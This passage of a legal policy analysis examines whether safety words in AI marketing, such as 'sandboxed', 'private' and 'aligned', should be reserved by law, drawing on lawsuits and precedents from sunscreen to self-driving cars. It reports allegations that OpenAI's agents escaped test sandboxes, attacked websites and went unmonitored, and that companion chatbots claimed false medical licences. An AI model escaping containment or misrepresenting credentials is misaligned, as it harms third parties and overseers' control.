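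Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. The states coordinated the suits, shared lawyers and used long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states also object to claims that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" and accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

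The eight states argue that OpenAI gave a false overall impression of safety. As evidence, they cite its largely abandoned nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The states may have trouble showing that the computing pledge influenced a download, since a parent can easily miss it. The age ratings are much easier to connect to a parent's choice because they appear where parents decide whether to allow the app.

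The suits also cover harms that have little to do with marketing, such as bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Even if a state proves that ChatGPT harmed someone, it still has to identify the claim that misled people. Nine state courts, including Florida's, have similar complaints before them, and their judges could reach different conclusions about what "safe" means to a parent.

Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October over safety claims about ChatGPT, which the state says often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. In August, a coalition of attorneys general had written to Altman that the company may have broken consumer protection laws, City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported.

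### California's case about sandboxes

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, comes closest to a test of the word "sandboxed". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave users and the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. The state argues that OpenAI broke its own policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

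California's complaint centres on the Hugging Face break-in, but the state adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company never set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The monitoring allegation may be easier to prove than a claim about what "sandbox" means, because a court can compare a written commitment with the company's records.

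OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and said, "We take misalignment seriously" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Pusateri did not say in either remark whether the assurances were true. The second remark could make it harder for AI sellers to argue that "aligned" is too vague to mean anything, because he used "misalignment" to describe agents that broke into other people's computers.

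OpenAI has a better argument in its technical report, where it said that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. A court might accept this for statements made before the first warnings. The argument would help less with statements from July, when some staff already knew that agents had got online without permission.

OpenAI could also argue that nobody bought ChatGPT because of a sandbox in its research department, and that a company's account of its research isn't advertising. A California precedent, *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), bears on the second argument. A customer challenged press releases and letters in which Nike defended conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The state's supreme court held that such statements could be commercial speech even though they didn't describe the shoes, so the ban on false advertising could apply to them. Nike settled before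 any court decided whether its statements were false. If judges treat OpenAI's assurances the same way, AI companies will have to be as careful in safety reports as they are in advertisements.

California also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is a claim about danger to the public. The state could win on that claim and lose on the sandbox statements, so sellers would learn little about safety words from a California victory unless the court ruled on the statements separately.

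### The nonprofits' suit

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on 12 November under the same California law, the Unfair Competition Law. It bans unfair and unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the companies' own warnings that AI could cause catastrophes and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The nonprofits want the court to stop the companies on the grounds that the technology is dangerous and nobody knows how to control it reliably.

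California accuses OpenAI of falsely reassuring the public, while the nonprofits accuse all five companies of doing something the companies themselves have warned is dangerous. Accurate advertising would be a good defence against California's accusation but no defence against the nonprofits'. A legal definition of "sandboxed" would therefore help a judge in California's case but hardly at all in the nonprofits'.

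### European and British rules

The test under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is much the same as the FTC's. A practice is misleading if it deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer, and is likely to lead to a purchase or other decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. National authorities can require a seller to prove its factual claims are accurate. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including displaying a trust mark without permission. A regulator could therefore act against a fake Larkdesk certificate without evidence of how buyers understood it.

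Italy has applied its version of these rules to a chatbot. In June 2025 the country's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its AI could invent false information. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. The process took well under a year, but it concerned inadequate warnings rather than a safety word, and the authority did not decide whether DeepSeek had broken the law.

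Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has similar rules and a much stronger penalty. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide, without going to court, that a company misled consumers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. The British and European rules mainly protect consumers, so a company that bought Larkdesk for its staff would have to rely on separate, generally weaker rules about misleading advertising to businesses.

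### Business buyers

The FTC protects businesses from exaggerated AI claims. The law firm DLA Piper counted 13 FTC cases about such claims between 2024 and May 2026, and seven of the latest eight concerned marketing to other businesses. The newest example in DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) is "Active Listening", a tool that supposedly used AI to pick up conversations from smart devices and target advertisements. The FTC alleges that the three companies behind it had no such technology and resold email lists. The companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000.

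Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, writes that the same standards apply whether the customer is a consumer or a sophisticated business. But a business with its own engineers may find it harder in practice to argue that the word "sandboxed" misled it. It will also usually have signed a contract that promises less than the marketing. Such a contract doesn't prevent the FTC from acting, but it can weaken the customer's own lawsuit.

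The "Active Listening" case is also relevant to products assembled from several companies' parts. The FTC accused two of the firms of supplying the third with deceptive marketing materials to use on its customers. If the company that provides Larkdesk's sandbox wrote a false description of it, and Larkdesk's maker copied that description into its advertisements, the FTC could pursue both companies.

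### Delay and small penalties

Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption from at least 2016, and the FTC acted in November 2020. The agency took more than a decade to bring a case against the dating site OkCupid, which it alleges gave an AI company nearly three million users' photographs in 2014, despite a privacy policy that promised not to share data in that way. OkCupid allegedly went to great lengths to conceal the sharing, which probably explains some of the delay. The settlement bars future misrepresentations but requires no payment, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*.

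The FTC's remedies are weak partly because a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away the method the agency had most often used to recover customers' money. As DLA Piper explains, the FTC must now usually win a final order in its own administrative process and then sue in federal court, unless the company agrees to pay or has broken another rule that allows refunds.

Suppose the word "secure" brings Larkdesk's maker an extra $1 million a year. If the FTC takes four years to act and then issues an order that requires no payment, the maker keeps $4 million, minus its lawyers' fees and the cost of a security programme it should have had anyway. On those figures, the order alone wouldn't deter a cynical seller.

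A company that violates an FTC order faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion over allegations that it had broken a 2012 privacy order, which had not required any payment. A first order is therefore a serious threat to a large company that expects to stay in business, but less of one to a start-up that may have closed or changed its product by the time investigators return.

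States can ask for penalties straight away, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI defendants. If a judge counted 80 losses of control, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted 100,000 Californians who had read a misleading assurance, it would be $500 million. A penalty on that scale is plausible, since in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

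Private lawsuits can also win customers money when an FTC settlement doesn't. Two of the agency's five commissioners voted against the Zoom settlement, objecting in part that it gave customers nothing. Zoom later agreed to pay $85 million to settle a class action over its encryption claims and several other privacy complaints. Google's Incognito users got no money from their class action, so customers can't count on private lawsuits for compensation either.

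### Industry review

Part of the advertising industry polices itself through the National Advertising Division (NAD), run by the nonprofit BBB National Programs. A competitor can file a challenge, or NAD can start a review itself. It then recommends that the advertiser keep, change or drop the claim. According to Fleischaker, these recommendations don't have the force of law, but regulators and opposing lawyers can use the public record. If a company refuses to cooperate, NAD can also refer it to the FTC.

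NAD has reviewed AI advertisements from three of the largest technology companies. Protzmann, in *AI Washing and the Law*, an NAD attorney's summary, describes the problems it found:

- Apple advertised some AI features as "Available Now" before it had released them.
- Google's promotional material for Gemini implied smooth, real-time performance that the AI may not consistently deliver.
- Microsoft supported productivity claims for its Copilot assistant with users' perceptions instead of objective data.

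The Microsoft review is the most relevant to safety words. Larkdesk's maker could survey its customers and find that 90% feel protected by its guardrails, but the survey would only measure how they feel. The Apple review would be relevant to a company that advertised a protection before it was fully installed, as a seller might when moving a "private" service to new servers.

A competitor that sues over an ambiguous word usually needs a survey of what buyers think it means, which is one of the main obstacles in court. NAD can decide for itself what an advertisement reasonably conveys and then ask the advertiser for its evidence, so a careful seller could challenge a rival's "secure sandbox" claim without first paying for a survey. NAD also has a fast track that aims to resolve simple disputes in about 20 business days.

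The fast track probably wouldn't suit a dispute over whether a sandbox can be escaped, because reviewers would need technical evidence, and NAD's lawyers might have to rely on outside experts to judge whether an attack test was serious. All three published examples concern what AI can do or when customers can get it. NAD also can't order refunds or penalties. NAD works best on a company that cares about its reputation and expects to keep advertising, which describes Apple and Microsoft better than a new firm selling its first AI agent.

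## Have words reserved by law worked in other markets?

Governments have defined marketing words by law for decades, with very uneven results. Reserving a word can change what sellers make, what buyers believe or how many people get hurt, but few studies measure all three. The best evidence that such a law reduced deaths comes from one that also forced companies to change the product.

### Sunscreen and medicine packs

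The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates sunscreen as a medicine. Its 2011 rule, *Labeling and Effectiveness Testing*, bans the word "waterproof" on labels because, the FDA explains, all sunscreens eventually wash off. Makers may write "water resistant" only after a test, and they must state a time, either 40 or 80 minutes. In the test, volunteers wearing the sunscreen spend 20 minutes at a time in the water, with breaks, until they reach the stated total. Technicians then measure how much ultraviolet light it takes to redden their skin.

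The rule probably changed sunscreen labels more than the sunscreen itself. In 1978 an FDA panel had proposed letting makers write "waterproof" on any product that lasted 80 minutes, so some makers could keep the same formula and replace the word with the number of minutes. The number is still more useful than the word, because swimmers can use it to decide when to put on more. But there seems to be no study of whether swimmers reapply sunscreen on time or burn less.

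The number is also only as reliable as the maker's test. In 2016 the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports found that 28 of 65 sunscreens gave less protection than labelled. Its method differed from the FDA's, so the result is weak evidence that makers broke the rule, but a good reason for independent retesting.

A label such as "sandboxed (held for 80 hours)" would copy this approach. But hacking agents search for weak points and improve every few months, while seawater removes sunscreen no better now than it did in 2011. An old 80-hour result could therefore soon mean very little.

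Child-resistant medicine packs are tested by having people try to open them. US law has required such packs for many medicines and household chemicals since the early 1970s. Under the legal definition, quoted in *Chasing red herrings*, they must be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open but not difficult for normal adults. The definition explicitly allows for some children still being able to open them.

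Testers give the closed pack to children aged 42 to 51 months, who have five minutes to open it. The testers then silently show them how and give them another five minutes. At least 85% of the children must fail to open it in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must still not have opened it after ten. The test begins with 50 children and can grow to 200 if the result is close. In a separate test, at least 90% of 100 adults aged 50 to 70 must be able to open the pack and close it again.

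The two pass marks are like a filter's block rate and false alarm rate. Until the 1990s, the adult panel included nobody over 45. Many older people struggled with the caps, and some left them off, which made the packs useless. The regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, changed the panel in 1995. A definition of "guardrailed" that required only a high block rate could fail in the same way, because customers would switch off a filter that kept stopping ordinary work.

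In 1996 Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the commission, compared deaths of children under five from swallowed prescription drugs before and after the rules, allowing for the long-term fall in accidental deaths and for changes in how many drugs people took. The packs were associated with a death rate up to 45% lower than it would have been without them, or about 460 fewer deaths from 1974 to 1992. Commission staff now credit the law as a whole with saving more than 900 children, according to *Chasing red herrings*.

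The economist Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that safety caps lulled parents into carelessness, and he found no clear benefit for aspirin. Rodgers's later work did find a benefit. A review, *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, reports that more than half of child poisonings still involve medicines or other substances in packs that comply with the rules. That figure doesn't show that the packs fail, because if nearly all medicines come in them, most poisonings will involve them even if the packs prevent many others.

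This is the strongest evidence that any of these rules reduced harm, but the law required companies to use the caps as well as reserving the phrase. If it had only barred makers of ordinary bottles from writing "child-resistant", many would presumably have kept the ordinary bottles and left the phrase off. The record therefore supports compulsory safeguards better than it supports reserved words.

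The comparison with child-resistant caps also fails because attackers can share their methods. Unlike a three-year-old who works out how to open a cap, someone who gets past Larkdesk's filter can post the method online for others to use. A filter that stopped 85% of attempts in the laboratory might then stop almost none.

### "Organic", "natural" and health claims on food

In the US a seller can call food "organic" only if at least 95% of its ingredients, excluding water and salt, come from certified organic production. The national rule took full effect in 2002. It restricts most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers, and a certifier accredited by the US Department of Agriculture inspects each farm every year. Very small farms don't need certification but must still follow the growing rules.

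The word "organic" does indicate a different product. In a pilot study of 571 samples of organic fruit and vegetables in 2010 and 2011, the department found that 96% had either no detectable pesticide or less than a twentieth of the legal limit for ordinary food. The national rule can't be the only cause, because Brian Baker and colleagues found residues on 23% of organic samples and 73% of conventional ones from 1994 to 1999, when states and private bodies ran their own organic schemes.

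Buyers read more into the word "organic" than the rule supports. In 2010, Jonathon Schuldt and Norbert Schwarz showed students nutrition labels for cookies. The students thought the organic cookies had fewer calories, though both labels gave the same number. A buyer who saw "sandboxed" on Larkdesk might likewise assume Larkdesk was private, even if the law had defined "sandboxed" perfectly.

Inspection doesn't stop determined fraud either. Between 2010 and 2017 Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, sold more than $142 million of grain as organic, most of which was not. He had some certified fields, which he used as cover for ordinary grain from elsewhere. In 2019 a court sentenced him to more than ten years in prison. Since March 2024 a stricter rule has required many more of the traders and brokers between farm and shop to be certified. The word "private" is open to similar fraud, because buyers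 can't see the difference and the evidence is in the seller's records. Larkdesk's maker could also start keeping customers' messages with one software update, whereas a farmer needs three years to convert a field to organic.

"Natural" has no comparable rule. Under an informal FDA policy, the word means that a food contains nothing artificial or synthetic that people wouldn't expect to find in it. The policy was not meant to cover pesticides or processing methods. But in a 2014 Consumer Reports survey, about two thirds of Americans thought that a "natural" processed food contained no ingredients grown with toxic pesticides. The FDA asked the public in 2015 whether it should define the word, and thousands of people replied, but it has still left the word largely undefined.

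Private lawsuits have partly filled the gap. In 2013 PepsiCo agreed to pay $9 million and remove "all natural" from its Naked juices, without admitting that the phrase was misleading. The settlement didn't define "natural", so other sellers still had to guess what it meant. Lawsuits over "aligned" could easily leave that word undefined too, since people disagree about whose wishes it covers just as they disagree about what is natural. The problem is arguably worse for "aligned", because a chemist can at least test a juice for synthetic vitamins.

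The European Union took a stricter approach to health claims on food. Sellers may use only claims on an official list, and each claim has a condition. For instance, a seller may say that vitamin C contributes to the normal function of the immune system if the food contains enough vitamin C. Member states submitted about 44,000 proposed claims, which officials merged into roughly 4,600. The main list, adopted in 2012, approved 222 of them. Scientists had rejected most of the others they assessed, and officials put some 2,000 claims about plants on hold.

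Companies responded partly by changing their recipes to fit the list. Danone had advertised its Actimel yoghurt drink for its bacteria, but withdrew its application for a health claim in 2010. It has since advertised that the drink's added vitamins support the immune system. That is true, but people who buy the drink for its bacteria still don't learn whether the bacteria work. Larkdesk's maker could do something similar by adding one cheap, certified feature and using the approved word in advertising for the whole product.

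An official list of approved claims suits vitamins because the effect of vitamin C doesn't change when a company releases a new bottle. But an approved claim about Larkdesk's filter would need new evidence for each version.

### "Light" cigarettes

Tobacco companies sold "light" cigarettes for decades on the basis of a test in which a machine smoked each brand in a standard way and measured the tar. Many light cigarettes had tiny holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke. The test didn't reflect how people smoked, because they took bigger puffs or covered the holes with their fingers, and so inhaled far more tar than the machine had measured. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute concluded that decades of changes to cigarette design had brought no benefit to public health.

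Since June 2010, US law has barred companies from calling cigarettes "light", "mild" or "low" without the FDA's permission. In a study published in *Tobacco Control*, Gregory Connolly and Hillel Alpert examined what happened next, using the companies' filings, sales figures and a survey of smokers.

When words such as "lights" were banned, Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, and other brands also replaced the banned words with colours. The filters let in about the same amount of air as before, so smokers were buying the same cigarettes under new names, and sales of the former lights did not change. A year after the ban, 92% of smokers said they could easily identify their usual brand, and 68% could name the colour of its pack. Philip Morris had helped by telling customers, on the last packs with the old name, to ask for Marlboro "in the gold pack".

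After a European ban on "light" and "mild" took effect in 2003, alongside a public information campaign, fewer British smokers believed that light cigarettes were less harmful. But Ron Borland and colleagues found that by 2005, British smokers' beliefs about light cigarettes didn't differ from those of Americans, who could still buy packs marked "light".

The cigarette case is the clearest failure on all three counts, since neither the product nor sales changed and the change in beliefs did not last. It is also the best evidence for the worry that sellers who lose "sandboxed" would switch to "isolated" or a picture of a padlock. Pack colours worked as a substitute because smokers had spent years learning which pack was which. AI sellers have had less time to teach buyers such associations, so a law passed soon might lead to less substitution. But buyers would not have to be taught to trust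 "isolated", because it already sounds protective.

### Naming cars that still need a driver

Four recent laws come closer to AI products. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Law | What sellers may not do | What they may do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, driver assistance | Name or describe the system in a way that implies the car drives itself | Use an accurate name, with a notice of the system's limits | In force since 2023 |
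| Great Britain, automated vehicles | Use any of eight terms, such as "self-driving", for an unauthorised vehicle | Use the terms once the vehicle has authorisation | Due in force on 7 January 2027 |
| California, health chatbots | Imply that an AI's advice comes from a licensed professional | Offer the advice without that implication | In force since January 2026 |
| European Union, green claims | Use a general claim such as "eco-friendly" without recognised proof | Specify the benefit clearly next to the claim | In force since 27 September 2026 |

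The California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 24011.5* bars any name that would lead a reasonable person to believe that a partly automated car can drive itself, or that it has functions it lacks. It doesn't list forbidden words. It also requires a separate notice of what the feature can and can't do, both when a customer buys the car and when a software update adds such a feature. This is a useful model for AI products, which also change after sale. A similar rule could require Larkdesk's maker to send a new notice whenever an update let the assistant do something new. Complying with the California law doesn't limit a company's liability for negligence or a defective product.

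California's best-known naming dispute began in 2021, before that law took effect, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) started investigating Tesla. An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025, and the agency adopted the judge's findings that December, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The decision held that both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* (2026) quotes the judge, who found the second name "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

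The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV instead gave the company 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot". The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing by 17 February 2026 and avoided the suspension. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving".

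Tesla is still contesting the decision in a lawsuit, arguing that nobody could buy or use either system without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous. It also complains that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied mostly on one law professor, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). Electrek, which is openly hostile to Tesla's position, replies that the company's own poll found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. That is well above the 15% or so that courts have accepted in some advertising cases, although a plainer name might also have confused some of those buyers.

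Tesla's customers have had more trouble than the state in challenging its self-driving claims. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that thousands of California buyers could not, for now, sue together over a claim that their cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. The ruling didn't decide whether the claim was false, and Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. One practical advantage of reserving a word by law is that a regulator enforcing it would not need to show what each buyer saw.

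In Europe, Tesla gave up the name "Full Self-Driving" without a court case. Germany's transport ministry had called the name misleading, and in October 2026 Tesla began using "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. In return, Germany backed Tesla's request for approval across the EU. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) notes that the American site kept the old name.

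The advertising around the name hardly changed. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that the new German page was mostly a translation of the American one. It still said that the car would drive customers "almost anywhere" under their supervision, and that the system was seven times safer than human drivers. A buyer who read the rest of the page could come away with much the same impression as before. Tesla did change the product by agreeing to limit how far the system may exceed the speed limit, but that came from the approval talks rather than the rule about names.

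In 2025, after a crash in a Xiaomi car killed three students, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous driving", "smart driving" or "intelligent driving". Xiaomi renamed its "Pilot Pro" system "Assisted Driving Pro", according to the UK's Department for Transport. The wording changed quickly, but there seems to be no published evidence yet on whether drivers pay more attention.

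Great Britain's law on marketing automated vehicles is meant to cover substitutes for restricted terms as well as the terms themselves. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* restrict eight terms, including "driverless", "drive itself" and "autonomous driving". Osborne Clarke's *Advertising and Marketing* (2026) explains that the restrictions also apply to a word or symbol that closely resembles one of these terms and that people could mistake for it. Sellers may still call a single feature "autonomous", as in "autonomous emergency braking", because "automated" and "autonomous" are restricted only when they describe the vehicle's overall abilities.

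"Autopilot", the name that misled the most drivers in the insurance institute's survey, is not on the list. To act against it, the government would have to use a second offence, which covers any marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. This offence can apply to colours, pictures and new phrases, but the government must prove that confusion is likely. Either offence can bring an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026).

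Surveys cited by the Department for Transport provide a baseline for judging the British rules. In 2018, 53% of UK drivers believed they could already buy a car that drives itself, as did 52% of UK car owners in 2022. If the figure is still near 50% after January 2027, removing the words will have done little to change that belief.

Cars are the closest of these precedents to AI assistants, because software updates change both. But regulators had powers over Tesla that they don't have over Larkdesk's maker. California could suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars, and Europe could withhold approval, whereas nobody needs a licence to sell an office assistant. Road law also distinguishes a car that needs a driver from one that doesn't, but there is no such legal distinction between a sandbox and a weaker form of isolation.

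### Chatbots that pose as doctors

The California Legislature's *AB 489*, a law on chatbots and health licences, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, licensing boards handle enforcement and can ask a court to stop a violation. In December 2025, the Medical Board of California planned a newsletter article and a new enforcement code, according to its *Legislative Analysis* (2025). There seems to be no published count of cases under the law yet, so its effect is unknown.

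Evidence from Pennsylvania suggests that such a rule may be hard to enforce. In May 2026 the state sued Character.AI, a role-playing service, over chatbots that allegedly claimed to be licensed professionals. Reporters from the news organisation Spotlight PA then tried ten other popular companion chatbots. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five sites claimed to hold a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false number when asked. The reporters sometimes had to describe a doctor character first, so ordinary users may meet such claims less often.

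An inspector can read the label on sunscreen or milk, but a chatbot makes new claims in every conversation, and its maker may not know about them. Larkdesk's advertisements could avoid the word "private" while the chatbot told a customer that nobody else would ever read the chat. A law on safety words for AI would therefore have to cover what the product says about itself, as AB 489 does for health licences. The maker would then need a working guardrail to comply.

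Some states have moved from restricting words to restricting the service. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A seller can't get round a ban on the service by changing the advertisement, because the ban, like the rule on medicine packs, applies to the product itself. A California bill, SB 903, would ban advertising chatbots as therapy and was still before the legislature in August 2026 (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*).

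### "Eco-friendly" in the European Union

Since 27 September 2026, an EU directive has banned general environmental claims unless sellers can support them with recognised excellent performance, such as an official EU ecolabel. The directive gives "climate friendly packaging" as an example of a general claim. Sellers without recognised proof can still make specific claims if they are true, such as the directive's example that all the energy used to make the packaging comes from renewable sources.

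The directive also bans sustainability labels unless a public authority set them up or they are based on a certification scheme with independent checks, so a company can no longer award itself a label of its own design.

The directive is the closest existing model for the disclosure rule suggested for "sandboxed" and "private". Official proof would be harder to arrange for these terms because no official body yet recognises excellent sandboxes, whereas ecolabels existed long before the directive.

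It is far too early to measure the directive's effect. National authorities have agreed to be more lenient at first with packaging that companies printed before the deadline, but not with online claims, which sellers can correct quickly. Britain, where the directive does not apply, may offer a comparison. Osborne Clarke reports that the UK's advertising regulator scanned 7.7 million online advertisements in late 2025 and found environmental claims in about 1% of them, often in absolute terms such as "sustainable". Similar scans in EU countries could show whether vague claims become rarer there, but not whether the products become cleaner.

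The comparison with AI fails most clearly for "aligned". A seller can replace "eco-friendly" with a measurable benefit such as lower energy use, because engineers agree on how to measure energy. There is no similar agreement on how to measure whether a model serves society.

### Free speech

In the US, a law that reserves a word has to survive the First Amendment, which protects advertising less than political speech but still protects it. Courts use a test from *Central Hudson*, a Supreme Court case of 1980 about advertising by an electricity company. It asks four questions:

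1. Is the advertisement about something lawful, and is it free of misleading claims? If not, the state may ban it.
2. Does the state have a substantial reason for the restriction?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that purpose?
4. Does it restrict no more speech than necessary?

A law that reserves a word can fail in court, as Florida's rule on "skim milk" did in 2017. Skimming removes most of the vitamin A along with the cream, and Florida allowed the name only if the seller put the vitamin back. The Ocheesee Creamery, a small Florida dairy, sold skim milk with nothing added, and the state wanted it to use a label such as "imitation skim milk". A federal appeals court ruled for the creamery. The product was skim milk as people ordinarily use the words, and the court held that a state can't make a truthful statement misleading just by adopting its own definition. Florida could have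 restricted less speech by requiring a note that the milk lacked vitamin A.

Suppose a state reserved "sandboxed" for products that use a virtual machine. Anthropic could make the creamery's argument about claude.ai, which runs code in gVisor. Engineers have long called that kind of isolation a sandbox, so describing claude.ai as "sandboxed" would be true in the word's ordinary technical sense. The state would be in a stronger position if it let Anthropic use the word and required a note on the type of isolation.

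Supporters of reserved words reply, correctly, that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. The first question, whether the advertising is misleading, therefore often decides the case. *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that Tesla told the DMV its false-advertising action violated the company's free speech rights. *Tesla’s free speech argument against California DMV's false-advertising case questioned* (Brice, 2024) reports that the judge doubted whether the names of Tesla's driving features were a matter of free speech. The DMV later ruled against Tesla.

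Courts let states ban claims that are misleading in themselves or that have misled people in practice. A state generally can't ban a word outright if it is only potentially misleading and sellers could use it honestly with an explanation. "Sandboxed" is probably only potentially misleading, since it is true of many products and misleads only people who think it covers more than it does. To ban the word completely, a legislature would need evidence of how buyers understand it, and nobody seems to have collected any.

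A disclosure rule faces an easier test. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court held that a state may require an advertiser to add purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. How long Larkdesk keeps messages and which websites its code can contact are facts of this kind. A state that tried to make sellers say in their advertisements whether their models are "aligned with human values" would probably lose in court, because the answer is not purely factual and uncontroversial.
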